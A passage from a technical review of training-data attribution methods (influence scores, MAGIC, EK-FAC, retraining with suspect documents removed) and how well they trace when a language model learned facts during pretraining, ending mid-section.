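Suppose a biography of someone else raises the log-probability of both "Ghent" and "Brussels" by 0.3, because the model learns that a city follows "was born in". The biography's score for "Ghent" alone is 0.3, but its contrast score, the change for "Ghent" minus the change for "Brussels", is 0. If a document about Verlinden raises "Ghent" by 0.3 and lowers "Brussels" by 0.1, its contrast score is 0.4. The contrast score depends on which wrong answer the developer chooses, so it makes sense to use the model's most likely mistakes.

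Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested a related measure, the negative log-odds, which compares a token's probability p with the probability of all other tokens combined. Its gradient differs from that of the usual loss by a simple factor:

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

If the finished model gives a token in the document a probability of 99%, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds. This can understate the influence of the words that taught the model the fact, since the model may have learned to predict them confidently. Using the log-odds gradient avoids this reduction, but it no longer matches the gradient used in training.

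In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the question with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept. They argue that a single example favours documents with similar wording, even when the developer is interested in something broader. They tested traits such as "evil" behaviour after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method would work for knowledge of biology. A simple version took 57 seconds per 1,000 documents, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. At those speeds, a window of 2.1 million documents would take about 33 hours with the simple version and 28 days with ordinary influence functions.

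### Choosing the unit

A document's gradient is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so a program can also score each token. This helps when a long biography mentions Verlinden's birthplace in only one sentence. Token scores can show where the influence comes from, but they don't exactly predict the effect of deleting a token, because the model's processing of each token also depends on the text before it.

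Averaging over all of a document's tokens can hide the contribution of the relevant sentence. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, some of them stated in 50 documents each, and added documents that resembled the test questions but did not answer them. In one test, plain gradient similarity recovered 1% of the documents that stated the facts. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. This test measures how well a method finds the documents that state a fact, not the most influential ones. On a separate benchmark that did involve retraining, log-odds also improved all three methods tested.

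For groups of documents, Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, start from the usual sum of scores and subtract a penalty for overlap:

value of a group ≈ Σᵢ (value of document i) − λ ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

Here uᵢ is the direction in which document i moves the weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For twenty identical documents, the first term is 20 times as large as for one, but the penalty is 400 times as large. If the twenty documents move the weights in unrelated directions, both terms are 20 times as large. GRASP uses a compressed version of this formula. In retraining tests with a 50-million-parameter model, it reached an average LDS of 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn.

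A data window can also serve as a group. Summing the document scores in each window gives a rough estimate of how much the recent window contributed compared with earlier ones. This only works if the method accounts for when the model trained on each document. EK-FAC at the final weights would give two identical documents the same score even if one came from the first window and the other from the last. SOURCE can give them different scores if they fall in different segments, and MAGIC can do so if its calculation covers both windows.

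## How far influence scores hold over a pretraining run

In the comparison by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly (LDS 0.983), but only for a short fine-tuning run. Lee and colleagues ran the closest test in pretraining in *MathaMAGICal*, where they applied MAGIC to models that learned arithmetic from scratch. MAGIC's scores could be just as accurate over 100 training steps but were useless over 400.

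### Arithmetic in 100-step windows

The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic took four forms: worked examples with every step written out, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The researchers tested the models on 200 problems of this missing kind, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained only on web text solved none of them, so the skill must have come from the arithmetic data.

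The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 problems by a third of the way through its run. Lee and colleagues picked four checkpoints from the period when it was learning to solve them. They trained each one for 100 more steps on new text and used MAGIC to score every 512-token block of that text. They then repeated the 100 steps 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on eight test problems.

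| Starting checkpoint | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Step 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Step 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Step 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Plain gradient similarity, calculated at the starting checkpoint, reached an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two 152M windows where the researchers tried it. It rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible, so a developer who only read the ranking would probably not have noticed that it was wrong. The researchers also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar but ran out of computing time.

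Unlike the original run, these windows used batches of 512 sequences instead of 64, a constant learning rate, and text that the original run had not yet reached. The number of problems solved barely changed within a window, rising at most from 1 to 8. The scores therefore explain a fall in loss over 100 steps, not the later jump in accuracy. A developer who dates knowledge by when the model starts answering correctly would be looking for the cause of that jump.

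### Longer windows and whole runs

With the 86-million-parameter model and batches of 256 sequences, windows of 100 steps had an LDS between 0.57 and 0.94. A window of 200 steps scored 0.28, and one of 400 steps scored −0.08, which is no better than chance. Smaller batches also seemed to lower the LDS. Windows with 512 sequences per batch scored between 0.97 and 0.99, while one with 64 scored 0.08. But the researchers held the amount of text fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and they could not separate the two effects. One window of 100 steps with 128 sequences per batch scored 0.854, so small batches may not lower the LDS much by themselves.

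Over the whole 30,518-step run, MAGIC gave no finite score for 44.7% of the blocks, because the sensitivity it carries backwards through training grew too large. The sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁸ over 17,500 steps, which is close to the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold.

Lee and colleagues then capped the sensitivity during the backward pass. Every block now had a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained models, so a measured correlation of 0.217 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The cap also changes what the scores measure, since they are no longer exact derivatives. The decline from 100 to 400 steps is better evidence that length is a problem, because those windows didn't need a cap.

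### Windows of a thousand steps

None of these tests covers a window of 1,000 steps, the usual distance between Pythia checkpoints. The obstacle at that length is accuracy. Even the example run with 500 checkpoints has windows of about 262 steps, which is between the lengths with scores of 0.28 and −0.08. Overflow would not be a problem, because a sensitivity that grows by 0.5% per step is only about 150 times larger after 1,000 steps.

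The limit will differ between runs because it depends on the learning rate and perhaps on the batch size. A developer could measure it directly by repeating the window with random blocks left out. Repeating a 262-step window 48 times takes about 12,600 steps, roughly a tenth of the example run. Repeating a 1,000-step window 48 times would take 48,000 steps, more than a third of the run.

It would take less compute to retrain over the window, save a checkpoint every 100 steps and score each 100-step piece separately. Each score would measure how much a document had lowered the loss by the end of its own piece, but not how much of that gain remained at the acquisition point. Models forget quickly at first, so adding up the scores would overstate the influence of older documents.

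Accurate scores for a recent window can still miss an important cause. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC's scores for short windows within the arithmetic phase were accurate for both models, with an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996. But the scores covered only the arithmetic text, so they could not show that the earlier code had made that text much easier to learn from. This is evidence against the strong form of the recent-window hypothesis, at least for a skill like arithmetic.

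### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of methods that follow the training run into mismatches between the formula and the actual training, approximations in the calculation, and small differences from rounding and hardware.

The most important mismatch is that many methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update. The researchers derived a version of the influence score for AdamW and tested it by removing one example from one training step, repeating the rest of the run and measuring the change. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested and from 0.33 to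 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, which assumes that doubling a shift in the weights exactly doubles its effect at each later step. This error grows with the learning rate and roughly with the square of the shift, and each step adds to it. In tests on small image classifiers, the scores ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate. The scores were less accurate for batches further from the end of the run.

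This may explain the failure over longer windows in *MathaMAGICal*, as the paper suggests. However, Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, which already takes the optimiser into account. They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On small classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If the method also works for language models, a developer could use it to judge how far back the scores are reliable.

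The learning rate creates a tradeoff for the recent-window search. When the rate is high, recent text accounts for more of what the model knows, but the influence scores lose accuracy after fewer steps. When it is low, the scores should stay accurate for longer, but more of what the model knows comes from text before the window.

### Documents that help at first and harm later

A document's influence can also change because the model has changed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Jin Hwa Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made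 it worse at the sparrow.

The researchers confirmed this by retraining without the dog. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes over the data, starting at different times. The effect on the cat was largest when the dog's influence score for the cat peaked. The most important time for the sparrow came earlier.

Their explanation starts from many slightly different versions of the weights around a checkpoint. If the loss on document i and the loss on question j tend to rise and fall together across these versions, learning the document helps with the question. The effect of removing the document is then approximately the covariance of the two losses. Now suppose the model is moving from an old solution to a new one, and a share p of the versions already use the new one. The covariance has two parts:

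Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) × (aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

Here a is the average loss under the old solution and b is the average loss under the new one. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 halfway through the change and about 0.01 when it is 99% complete, so influence can peak during the transition. The sign of the second part depends on the losses. The document helps the model if the new solution lowers the loss on both the document and the question, and hinders the model if the new solution lowers the loss on the question but raises it on the document.

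Something similar could happen with Ada Verlinden's birthplace. A biography of a Belgian born in Brussels might help at first by teaching the model to guess a Belgian city. Once the model has to tell one Belgian from another, the same biography might pull its answer towards Brussels.

The paper's language-model experiments concern structure rather than facts. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets very early on, and vice versa, but each soon began to hinder learning of the other. In a 3-million-parameter model, the researchers gave repeated patterns four times their normal weight for 500 steps. The model learned to continue such patterns sooner when this began at step 4,000 or 5,000, but doing it near the start of training delayed the skill or prevented it from forming properly.

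If facts behave the same way, a score from the final checkpoint could have the wrong sign for a document that mattered earlier. A score summed over the whole run could be close to zero because help at one stage cancels harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues suggest this cancellation is possible but do not demonstrate it. The possibility is still a reason to compute scores near the point where the model learns a fact, as well as at the end of training.

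### Finding the sentences behind a fact

Most WMDP-Bio questions test facts rather than a skill like arithmetic. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores find the text that states a fact. They trained GPT-2-type models on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and tested them on relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They included only facts whose two entities, here Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the training data.

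For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence their filter identified as naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Its accuracy was only 3.7 points below the first model's 18.8% on the openly licensed text and 3.2 points below its 20.5% on Wikipedia.

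These net figures understate how much the answers changed. The first Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts. The second got 261 of those wrong, but was right on about 158 others that the first had missed. Some of these gains probably came from the filter removing competing answers. With "Warsaw" mostly gone from the data, for example, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance also played a part, since the researchers trained only one pair of models on each corpus and gave the two models their data in different orders. The second model still answered correctly on about 60% of the 660 facts, though the filter had removed nearly all the text that seemed to support them. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the models may have guessed from related facts.

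The researchers then looked at the facts that the second model had lost, since these were the most likely to depend on the removed text. They scored the removed sentences and 5 million others, using the contrast between a right and a wrong answer. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences from the openly licensed text named both entities, as did 26% from Wikipedia. That is far better than chance. If there are a hundred such sentences among 5 million, a random list of ten will contain one about once in 5,000 tries. But most of the sentences on a developer's list would still not state the fact.

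For the Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues classified the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact. Only 19% named both entities in the fact, and 66% named just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

Some of the one-entity sentences may have been real causes. The filter had removed many of them along with the rest, but every one counts as a miss in the precision figures. The researchers did not retrain the model with only those sentences removed, so the experiment can't separate useful evidence from errors in the scores.

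### Stating a fact and teaching it

Keyword search keeps its advantage at finding documents that state a fact even when the search covers a full pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues compared BM25, TrackStar and the embedding method Gecko on about 5,400 facts, searching the whole training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table gives the average result of their one-step test for the top ten passages.

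| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Rise in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The one-step test is biased in TrackStar's favour, but it also shows that the other passages TrackStar retrieved were not just noise. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of its top passages contained at least part of the answer, though many did not state the fact. Such passages could make the model more likely to give that answer in general. Others were plainly irrelevant, such as the top passage for the question of where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about games and comics.

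In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the 40 factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For some of the other questions, the document that stated the answer may not have been in the sample.

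The lower figure for the larger model seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that larger models' influential passages were more likely to state the fact. But the studies used different methods, and Ruis and colleagues' two models shared only 16 of the 40 questions. A difference between 22 and 12 questions is weak evidence of a trend with model size.

For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when it was in the sample. Those documents often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with other numbers, sometimes in code. A document that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same type. If practical laboratory skills are similar, a search for documents that contain the answers would miss much of the text the model learned those skills from.

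Keyword search and gradient methods disagree partly because the gradient methods make errors. Yu and colleagues tested them on invented facts, which the model could only have learned from the documents stating them. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each had fifty. Since the documents had taught the model the facts, this was a failure of the method. The fixes described earlier, log-odds and top-token scoring, also improved the rankings on a separate benchmark. When the researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, the drop in accuracy was 30% without the fixes and 46% with them.

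But better methods would not remove the disagreement entirely. In the *TRAK* experiments, removing every sentence labelled as stating a fact did less damage than removing the sentences that TRAK selected. Most of the facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' study also survived the removal of the sentences that stated them. A low influence score is therefore weak evidence that a document stating the fact had no effect, and a high score for a document that doesn't state it may be correct. A developer should use both influence scores and a search for documents that state the fact to collect suspects.

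### Groups of documents and averages over runs

Defenders of influence scores can reply that single documents are the hardest case. Totals for large groups of documents and averages over several training runs should be more stable, because random errors partly cancel.

The arithmetic experiments show how unstable single scores are. Lee and colleagues ran four windows on identical blocks, changing only the batch size, the optimiser or a numerical setting. The correlations between the windows' block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different random seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. A ranking can therefore predict the effects of removal almost perfectly in one run and be nearly useless for predicting them in another.

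Patterns by type of text did carry over. In the window where the skill first appeared, worked examples were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the text overall. Isolated facts were 2.1 times as common, and web text was only 0.16 times as common. The ordering was similar across settings and model sizes. It also matched how much damage resulted when the researchers deleted each of the four types of arithmetic and retrained, although four items would line up by chance one time in 24.

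However, worked examples were also 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%. The average score for each type changed sign between windows. So the same types of text consistently had large effects in one direction or the other, but the group totals that a developer would want were not stable.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide stronger evidence for scoring groups. They studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they scored all the text from the period in which these heads formed. They then removed the highest-scoring sequences, up to 10% of that text, and retrained the models. The heads formed later or more weakly, while removing the same amount at random had almost no effect. Repeating the high-scoring sequences made the heads form sooner.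 Synthetic text based on the smallest model's high-scoring sequences also made the heads form sooner in the larger models.

The induction heads eventually reached a similar strength whichever sequences the researchers removed. The influential sequences were spread evenly over the training steps, and the heads still developed to some extent when the model was trained on a random 5% of the text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential sequences mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. Induction heads are useful for nearly all text, so this may not apply to a rare fact. But removing the most influential documents from a recent window may only delay an ability that much of the training text supports.

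Sindlinger and colleagues also found better results for groups than for individual sentences. In most of their tests, sentences with the target fact or grammatical pattern scored higher on average than the rest of the text, even where many of them ranked poorly. Group averages help a developer who already suspects a group of documents, such as papers on one topic, and wants to know whether it matters more than other text. They are less useful for finding the twenty documents that mention Verlinden's birthplace.

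The case for averaging over runs is more theoretical. Suppose two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.05, and each run gives an independent, noisy measurement of the same underlying values. The correlation between two averages of n runs each would then be

0.05n / (1 + 0.05(n − 1))

Averages over 10 runs would have a correlation of about 0.34, and reaching 0.8 would take 76 runs. That many runs may be practical for short windows of small models, but not for a large pretraining run. If the true correlation between runs is zero, averaging will never produce a stable ranking.

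Influence scores averaged across runs also describe a typical run, which helps a developer choosing data for the next model. The developer still needs scores from an existing model's own run to explain why that model learned a fact at a particular checkpoint.

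## Testing suspects by retraining without them

Text searches and influence scores give a developer a list of suspect documents. To find out whether the model learned a fact from them, the developer has to retrain it without them and ask about the fact again. Nadkarni and colleagues found a way to do this for one short stretch of pretraining at a time, and tried it on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models.

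### Rerunning one window

They first selected the questions the model learned at the checkpoint at the end of the window. They then replaced every document in the window that matched one of those questions with an unrelated document from the next window, of the same length where possible. They retrained the model over the altered window with the original optimiser state and learning rates, and compared the result with reruns over the unaltered window.

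Replacing a document instead of deleting it leaves the other text in place. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals.

A question counts as "definitively learned" at a checkpoint if the model answered it wrongly at every earlier checkpoint and correctly at every checkpoint from then until a fixed step, which was 10,000 for the smaller model and 30,000 for the larger. The rule ignores answers after that step, so mistakes near the end of training can't affect the recorded learning date, but the rule also doesn't show whether the finished model still knew the fact.

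Requiring a wrong answer at every earlier checkpoint is practical only near the start of training. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 42% chance of being wrong at three checkpoints in a row, but only a 0.3% chance of being wrong at twenty. In later windows, the rule would discard most questions because of a lucky guess at an earlier checkpoint.

The researchers chose windows very early in training, when the models were learning the most. The 1-billion-parameter model's windows were 500 steps long and ended between steps 1,500 and 3,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's were 150 steps long and ended at steps 2,150 and 3,150. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the smaller model for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, or 2.1 million tokens per step. At that rate, a 500-step window holds about 1.05 billion tokens, close to the 1.1 billion in the example run with 500 checkpoints.

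### Facts that link two names

The first set of questions came from ParaRel, a collection of facts that link two names, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model saw each sentence without the final name and ranked a list of candidates for it. Nadkarni and colleagues tested between 62 and 367 newly learned facts in each of four windows, with five reruns per condition.

They first replaced every document that contained both names from any of these facts, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a window. Accuracy fell in all four windows but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. If those documents had been the only cause of the model's accuracy, it should have fallen to the baseline.

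Some of the remaining accuracy may not depend on any document about the two names. ParaRel includes items such as "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari", which a model can get right by copying a word from the question. A model that learned to copy during the window would answer many such items correctly for the first time, no matter which documents the researchers replaced.

Next, the researchers replaced every document that contained either name, which made up 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and 28% to 53% of the tokens. The models no longer learned the facts at all, so the window contained something they needed. This supports the recent-window hypothesis less than it may seem to, because the researchers had selected facts that the models still got wrong at the start of the window. A model trained on nothing relevant during the window should keep getting them wrong, even if earlier text had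 brought it close to the right answer. The tenth statement of Ada Verlinden's birthplace was necessary in the same way, although it produced only 15% of the total rise.

Two further checks suggest that the effect was specific to the targeted facts. Accuracy on all other ParaRel questions barely changed. When the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones about the same kind of fact for other names, such as other capitals for a question about the capital of Greece, accuracy on the targeted questions fell about as much as it did with unrelated documents.

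In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved matching documents from the next window into the current one. The models then learned more of the next window's facts early, but not all of them, which again suggests that other text contributed.

These windows are a favourable case for the recent-window hypothesis because the models had trained on so little text before them. The 1-billion-parameter model's window, from step 1,500 to step 2,000, contained a quarter of all the text it had trained on by then. The 7-billion-parameter model's windows contained about 7% and 5%. Halfway through the example run, the latest window contains only 0.4% of the text so far. Even in this favourable case, the smaller model learned many facts after the researchers had removed every document in its window that named both parts of the fact.

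### Exam questions

Most WMDP-Bio questions don't reduce to a pair of names, so the next experiment is closer to what a developer would face. Nadkarni and colleagues took newly learned questions from three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. For each question, they searched the documents in the window, either by keyword with BM25 or by meaning with Dense Passage Retriever, and replaced the 1,000 that ranked highest. These replacements changed between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents. The table gives average accuracy over three reruns.

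| Test | Model | Questions | Unaltered window | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 160 | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 77 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 47 | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 50 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 1B | 424 | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7B | 353 | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

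Accuracy fell in every case, but stayed well above the baseline of 25% to 28%. Replacing the keyword matches removed between 22% (MMLU, 1B) and 66% (MMLU, 7B) of the gain over that baseline. The true shares of learning removed are probably lower, because models score below the baseline on questions they are about to learn. In a related experiment, the models answered only 12% to 21% of the next checkpoint's questions correctly after reruns over the unaltered window.

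A longer list of suspects would probably not have helped much. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 barely changed the results. The model must have learned the rest from documents the search ranked low, combinations of documents, or earlier windows.

Keyword search had a larger effect than search by meaning throughout, which fits its better record at finding relevant documents. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the keyword matches were longer. For the smaller model's MMLU questions, they made up 17.9% of the tokens in the window, compared with 10.9% for the matches by meaning.

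### Noise and controls

These questions were chosen because the model had answered them all correctly at the original checkpoint, but reruns on identical text got only 78% to 90% of them right. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53 points lower after training on the altered window than at the original checkpoint, and 38 points lower than in the unaltered reruns. The 15-point gap between those two figures comes from differences between runs.

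The experiments lack an important comparison with replacing the same number of random documents. The model has only just started answering a newly learned question correctly, so almost any disturbance might make it answer incorrectly again. The other ParaRel questions are a poor check on this because the model had known some of them for a long time and still got many others wrong. Their average accuracy could hold steady even if the model got worse at borderline questions.

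Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, show how much a tiny change in the data can disturb a training run. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch in eight groups of four. The models in each group were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the models with a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth model kept the original row. By the end of training, the distance between the weights of the altered and unaltered models was 44% of the distance between models that had started from different random weights. This distance was almost the same for all three kinds of text.

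This drift can look like learning. At the end of training, the clearest difference between altered and unaltered models was in their loss on a passage that the altered models had never been trained on. Speck and Shepard got a cleaner result by comparing two altered models. In all eight groups, fifty steps after the change, the model trained on a passage had a loss on it about 0.04 lower than the model trained on the other passage. A developer should likewise compare the run without the suspects to a run with something else removed, as well as to the unaltered run.

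Fully repeatable training doesn't solve the problem, because it guarantees the same result only from the same text, and the drift begins as soon as one row differs. Repeating the altered run gives the same answer each time, so the developer has to vary something, such as the choice of replacement documents, to find out how much results differ by chance.

In fine-tuning studies, removing suspect documents has often had no more effect than removing random ones. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their influence on broad behaviours. Retraining without the top 10% or 25% did not have a significantly larger effect than retraining without random documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model says that a question can't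 be answered. Deleting the top-ranked 2.5% had weak and inconsistent effects across four models, sometimes in the wrong direction.

But the same examples had strong effects when Luo and colleagues rewrote their answers instead of deleting them, and stronger effects than random examples rewritten in the same way. The ranking had therefore found examples that could change the model, even though they weren't necessary. A developer could do the same with suspect documents about a harmless fact, changing "Ghent" to "Bruges" and checking whether the model then answers "Bruges". If it does, the documents can affect the answer, but that doesn't show that removing them would keep the model from learning the fact.

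Both studies concern general behaviours that many examples can teach. Deletion can work much better when few other documents teach the same thing, as in Lee and colleagues' training runs without worked examples of arithmetic.

### The nearest test on hazardous knowledge

Quirke and colleagues have come closest to testing suspects for hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strongly filtered data, using 130 million tokens. About 85% of these tokens came from the papers supplied with WMDP as a forget set, and the rest came from the data O'Brien and colleagues had used in the last stage of training. They then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the loss on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio.

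To check the scores, the model was fine-tuned again without the 10% of tokens that had the most influence, and once more without a random 10%. The loss rose by 0.062 without the influential tokens and by 0.003 without the random ones, so the tokens with the highest scores clearly mattered.

The effect was still small. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the correct letter, a rise of 0.062 lowers a probability of 50% to about 47%. That would change few answers, though the paper doesn't report accuracy.

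The effect may be small partly because of how the researchers removed tokens. They set the loss on those tokens to zero, which keeps the batches and the data order unchanged. The model no longer learns to predict a removed token, but the token stays in its input, so the model can still use it to predict the tokens that follow. Cutting the text out altogether might have had a larger effect.

The random 10% is also a weak control, because every paper contains many words, such as "the" and "however", that have little to do with biology. A random selection of technical terms from the same papers would be a harder test, and could show whether the scores reflect more than the topic.

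Tracing knowledge through pretraining is more difficult than this experiment in several ways:

- The filtered model had read little of this kind of biology before, so most of the cause had to lie in the 130 million tokens. In ordinary pretraining, earlier windows contribute too.
- Most of the text was relevant, whereas specialised biology makes up only a small part of ordinary web text.
- The fine-tuning lasted about 1,000 steps at a low learning rate and changed only a small set of added weights. This should keep MAGIC's straight-line approximation accurate for longer than in pretraining, where its scores failed over 400 steps.
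- The researchers tested the model as soon as the fine-tuning ended, so there was no later text from which it could have learned the same facts.

### A study of the whole chain

No published study appears to have carried out all the steps for hazardous knowledge in pretraining, from working out when the model learned it to finding suspects in the recent data and retraining without them. O'Brien and colleagues' release would provide the materials for such a study, and the training run of their unfiltered model is about as long as the example run with 500 windows.

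The study would first need enough questions. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered 43.2% of the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions correctly. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, it got about 210 right without guessing. Spread evenly over 500 windows, those 210 would provide less than one new question per window, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues had at least 47 per window.

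Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided this problem by running ten unrelated experiments within a single 210-billion-token training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the text. They reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to the experiments was almost the same as the original model's (55.2% compared with 55.5%). A tracing study could similarly rerun one long stretch of training, replacing each question's suspects in the window before that question's acquisition point.

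This works only if replacing the suspects for one question doesn't affect the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence as follows. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the training run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

They also give a test that takes little compute for whether experiments affect one another. They briefly trained an existing checkpoint on text in which the data for one experiment made up about 1%, measured the results of all the experiments, and repeated this for each of the others. They found no sign that their experiments affected one another. But when they did the same with standard benchmarks, training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 points. Questions about the same virus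 are probably more like the benchmarks than like the unrelated experiments, so the study should keep questions with overlapping suspects in the same group.

### Choosing the controls

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used stricter controls. They took a small English model, continued its pretraining on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. They wanted to know how many facts the model carried over from English, so they had to keep it from learning the same facts from the Persian text. They trained one model for each version of that text:

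| Persian training text | Accuracy with similar wrong answers | Accuracy with random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Everything | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones naming the subject | 28.0% | 35.2% |
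| Without random sentences, keeping all that name a subject or answer | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The random removal cut 7.8% of the tokens, close to the 8.5% lost when the researchers removed every sentence naming a subject, but had almost no effect on accuracy. The loss of text alone therefore can't explain the fall from 46.6% to 32.4%.

Removing sentences that named both the subject and the answer caused less than half of that fall. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned facts from neighbouring sentences in the same document. This probably isn't the only explanation, because models in the OLMo 2 experiments still learned many of the facts even when researchers replaced whole documents.

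The choice of wrong answers also affects the score. A model can often guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran, which is enough when the wrong answers are foreign cities but not when they are other Iranian cities. The model that had never read the subjects' names in Persian scored ten points higher when the wrong answers were random. A study on WMDP-Bio should likewise check that the wrong options are similar enough to the right one that a model can't guess it from the general topic. Otherwise a model may seem to know what it is only guessing.

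The replacement text can itself affect the results. Neutral sentences about the subject lowered accuracy more than leaving the subject out did, perhaps because the model learned to repeat the neutral wording. If a study continues training past the altered window, the replacements should come from text outside the training run. If they came from the next window, as in the OLMo 2 experiments, the model would train on them twice.

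A developer could instead change only a few words. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced gender bias in the OLMo 2 models by swapping pronouns, which altered less than 1% of the tokens in a window. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names in a pretraining corpus with placeholders such as "PERSON184", and the resulting models could recall almost no facts without a text to consult. The names in the test questions were replaced too, which may explain part of that effect. Placeholders preserve a document's topic and style, but they would not hide a general principle or a laboratory method that involves no names.

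### Groups, window lengths and cost

The study could divide the questions at random into three groups and rotate three treatments among them:

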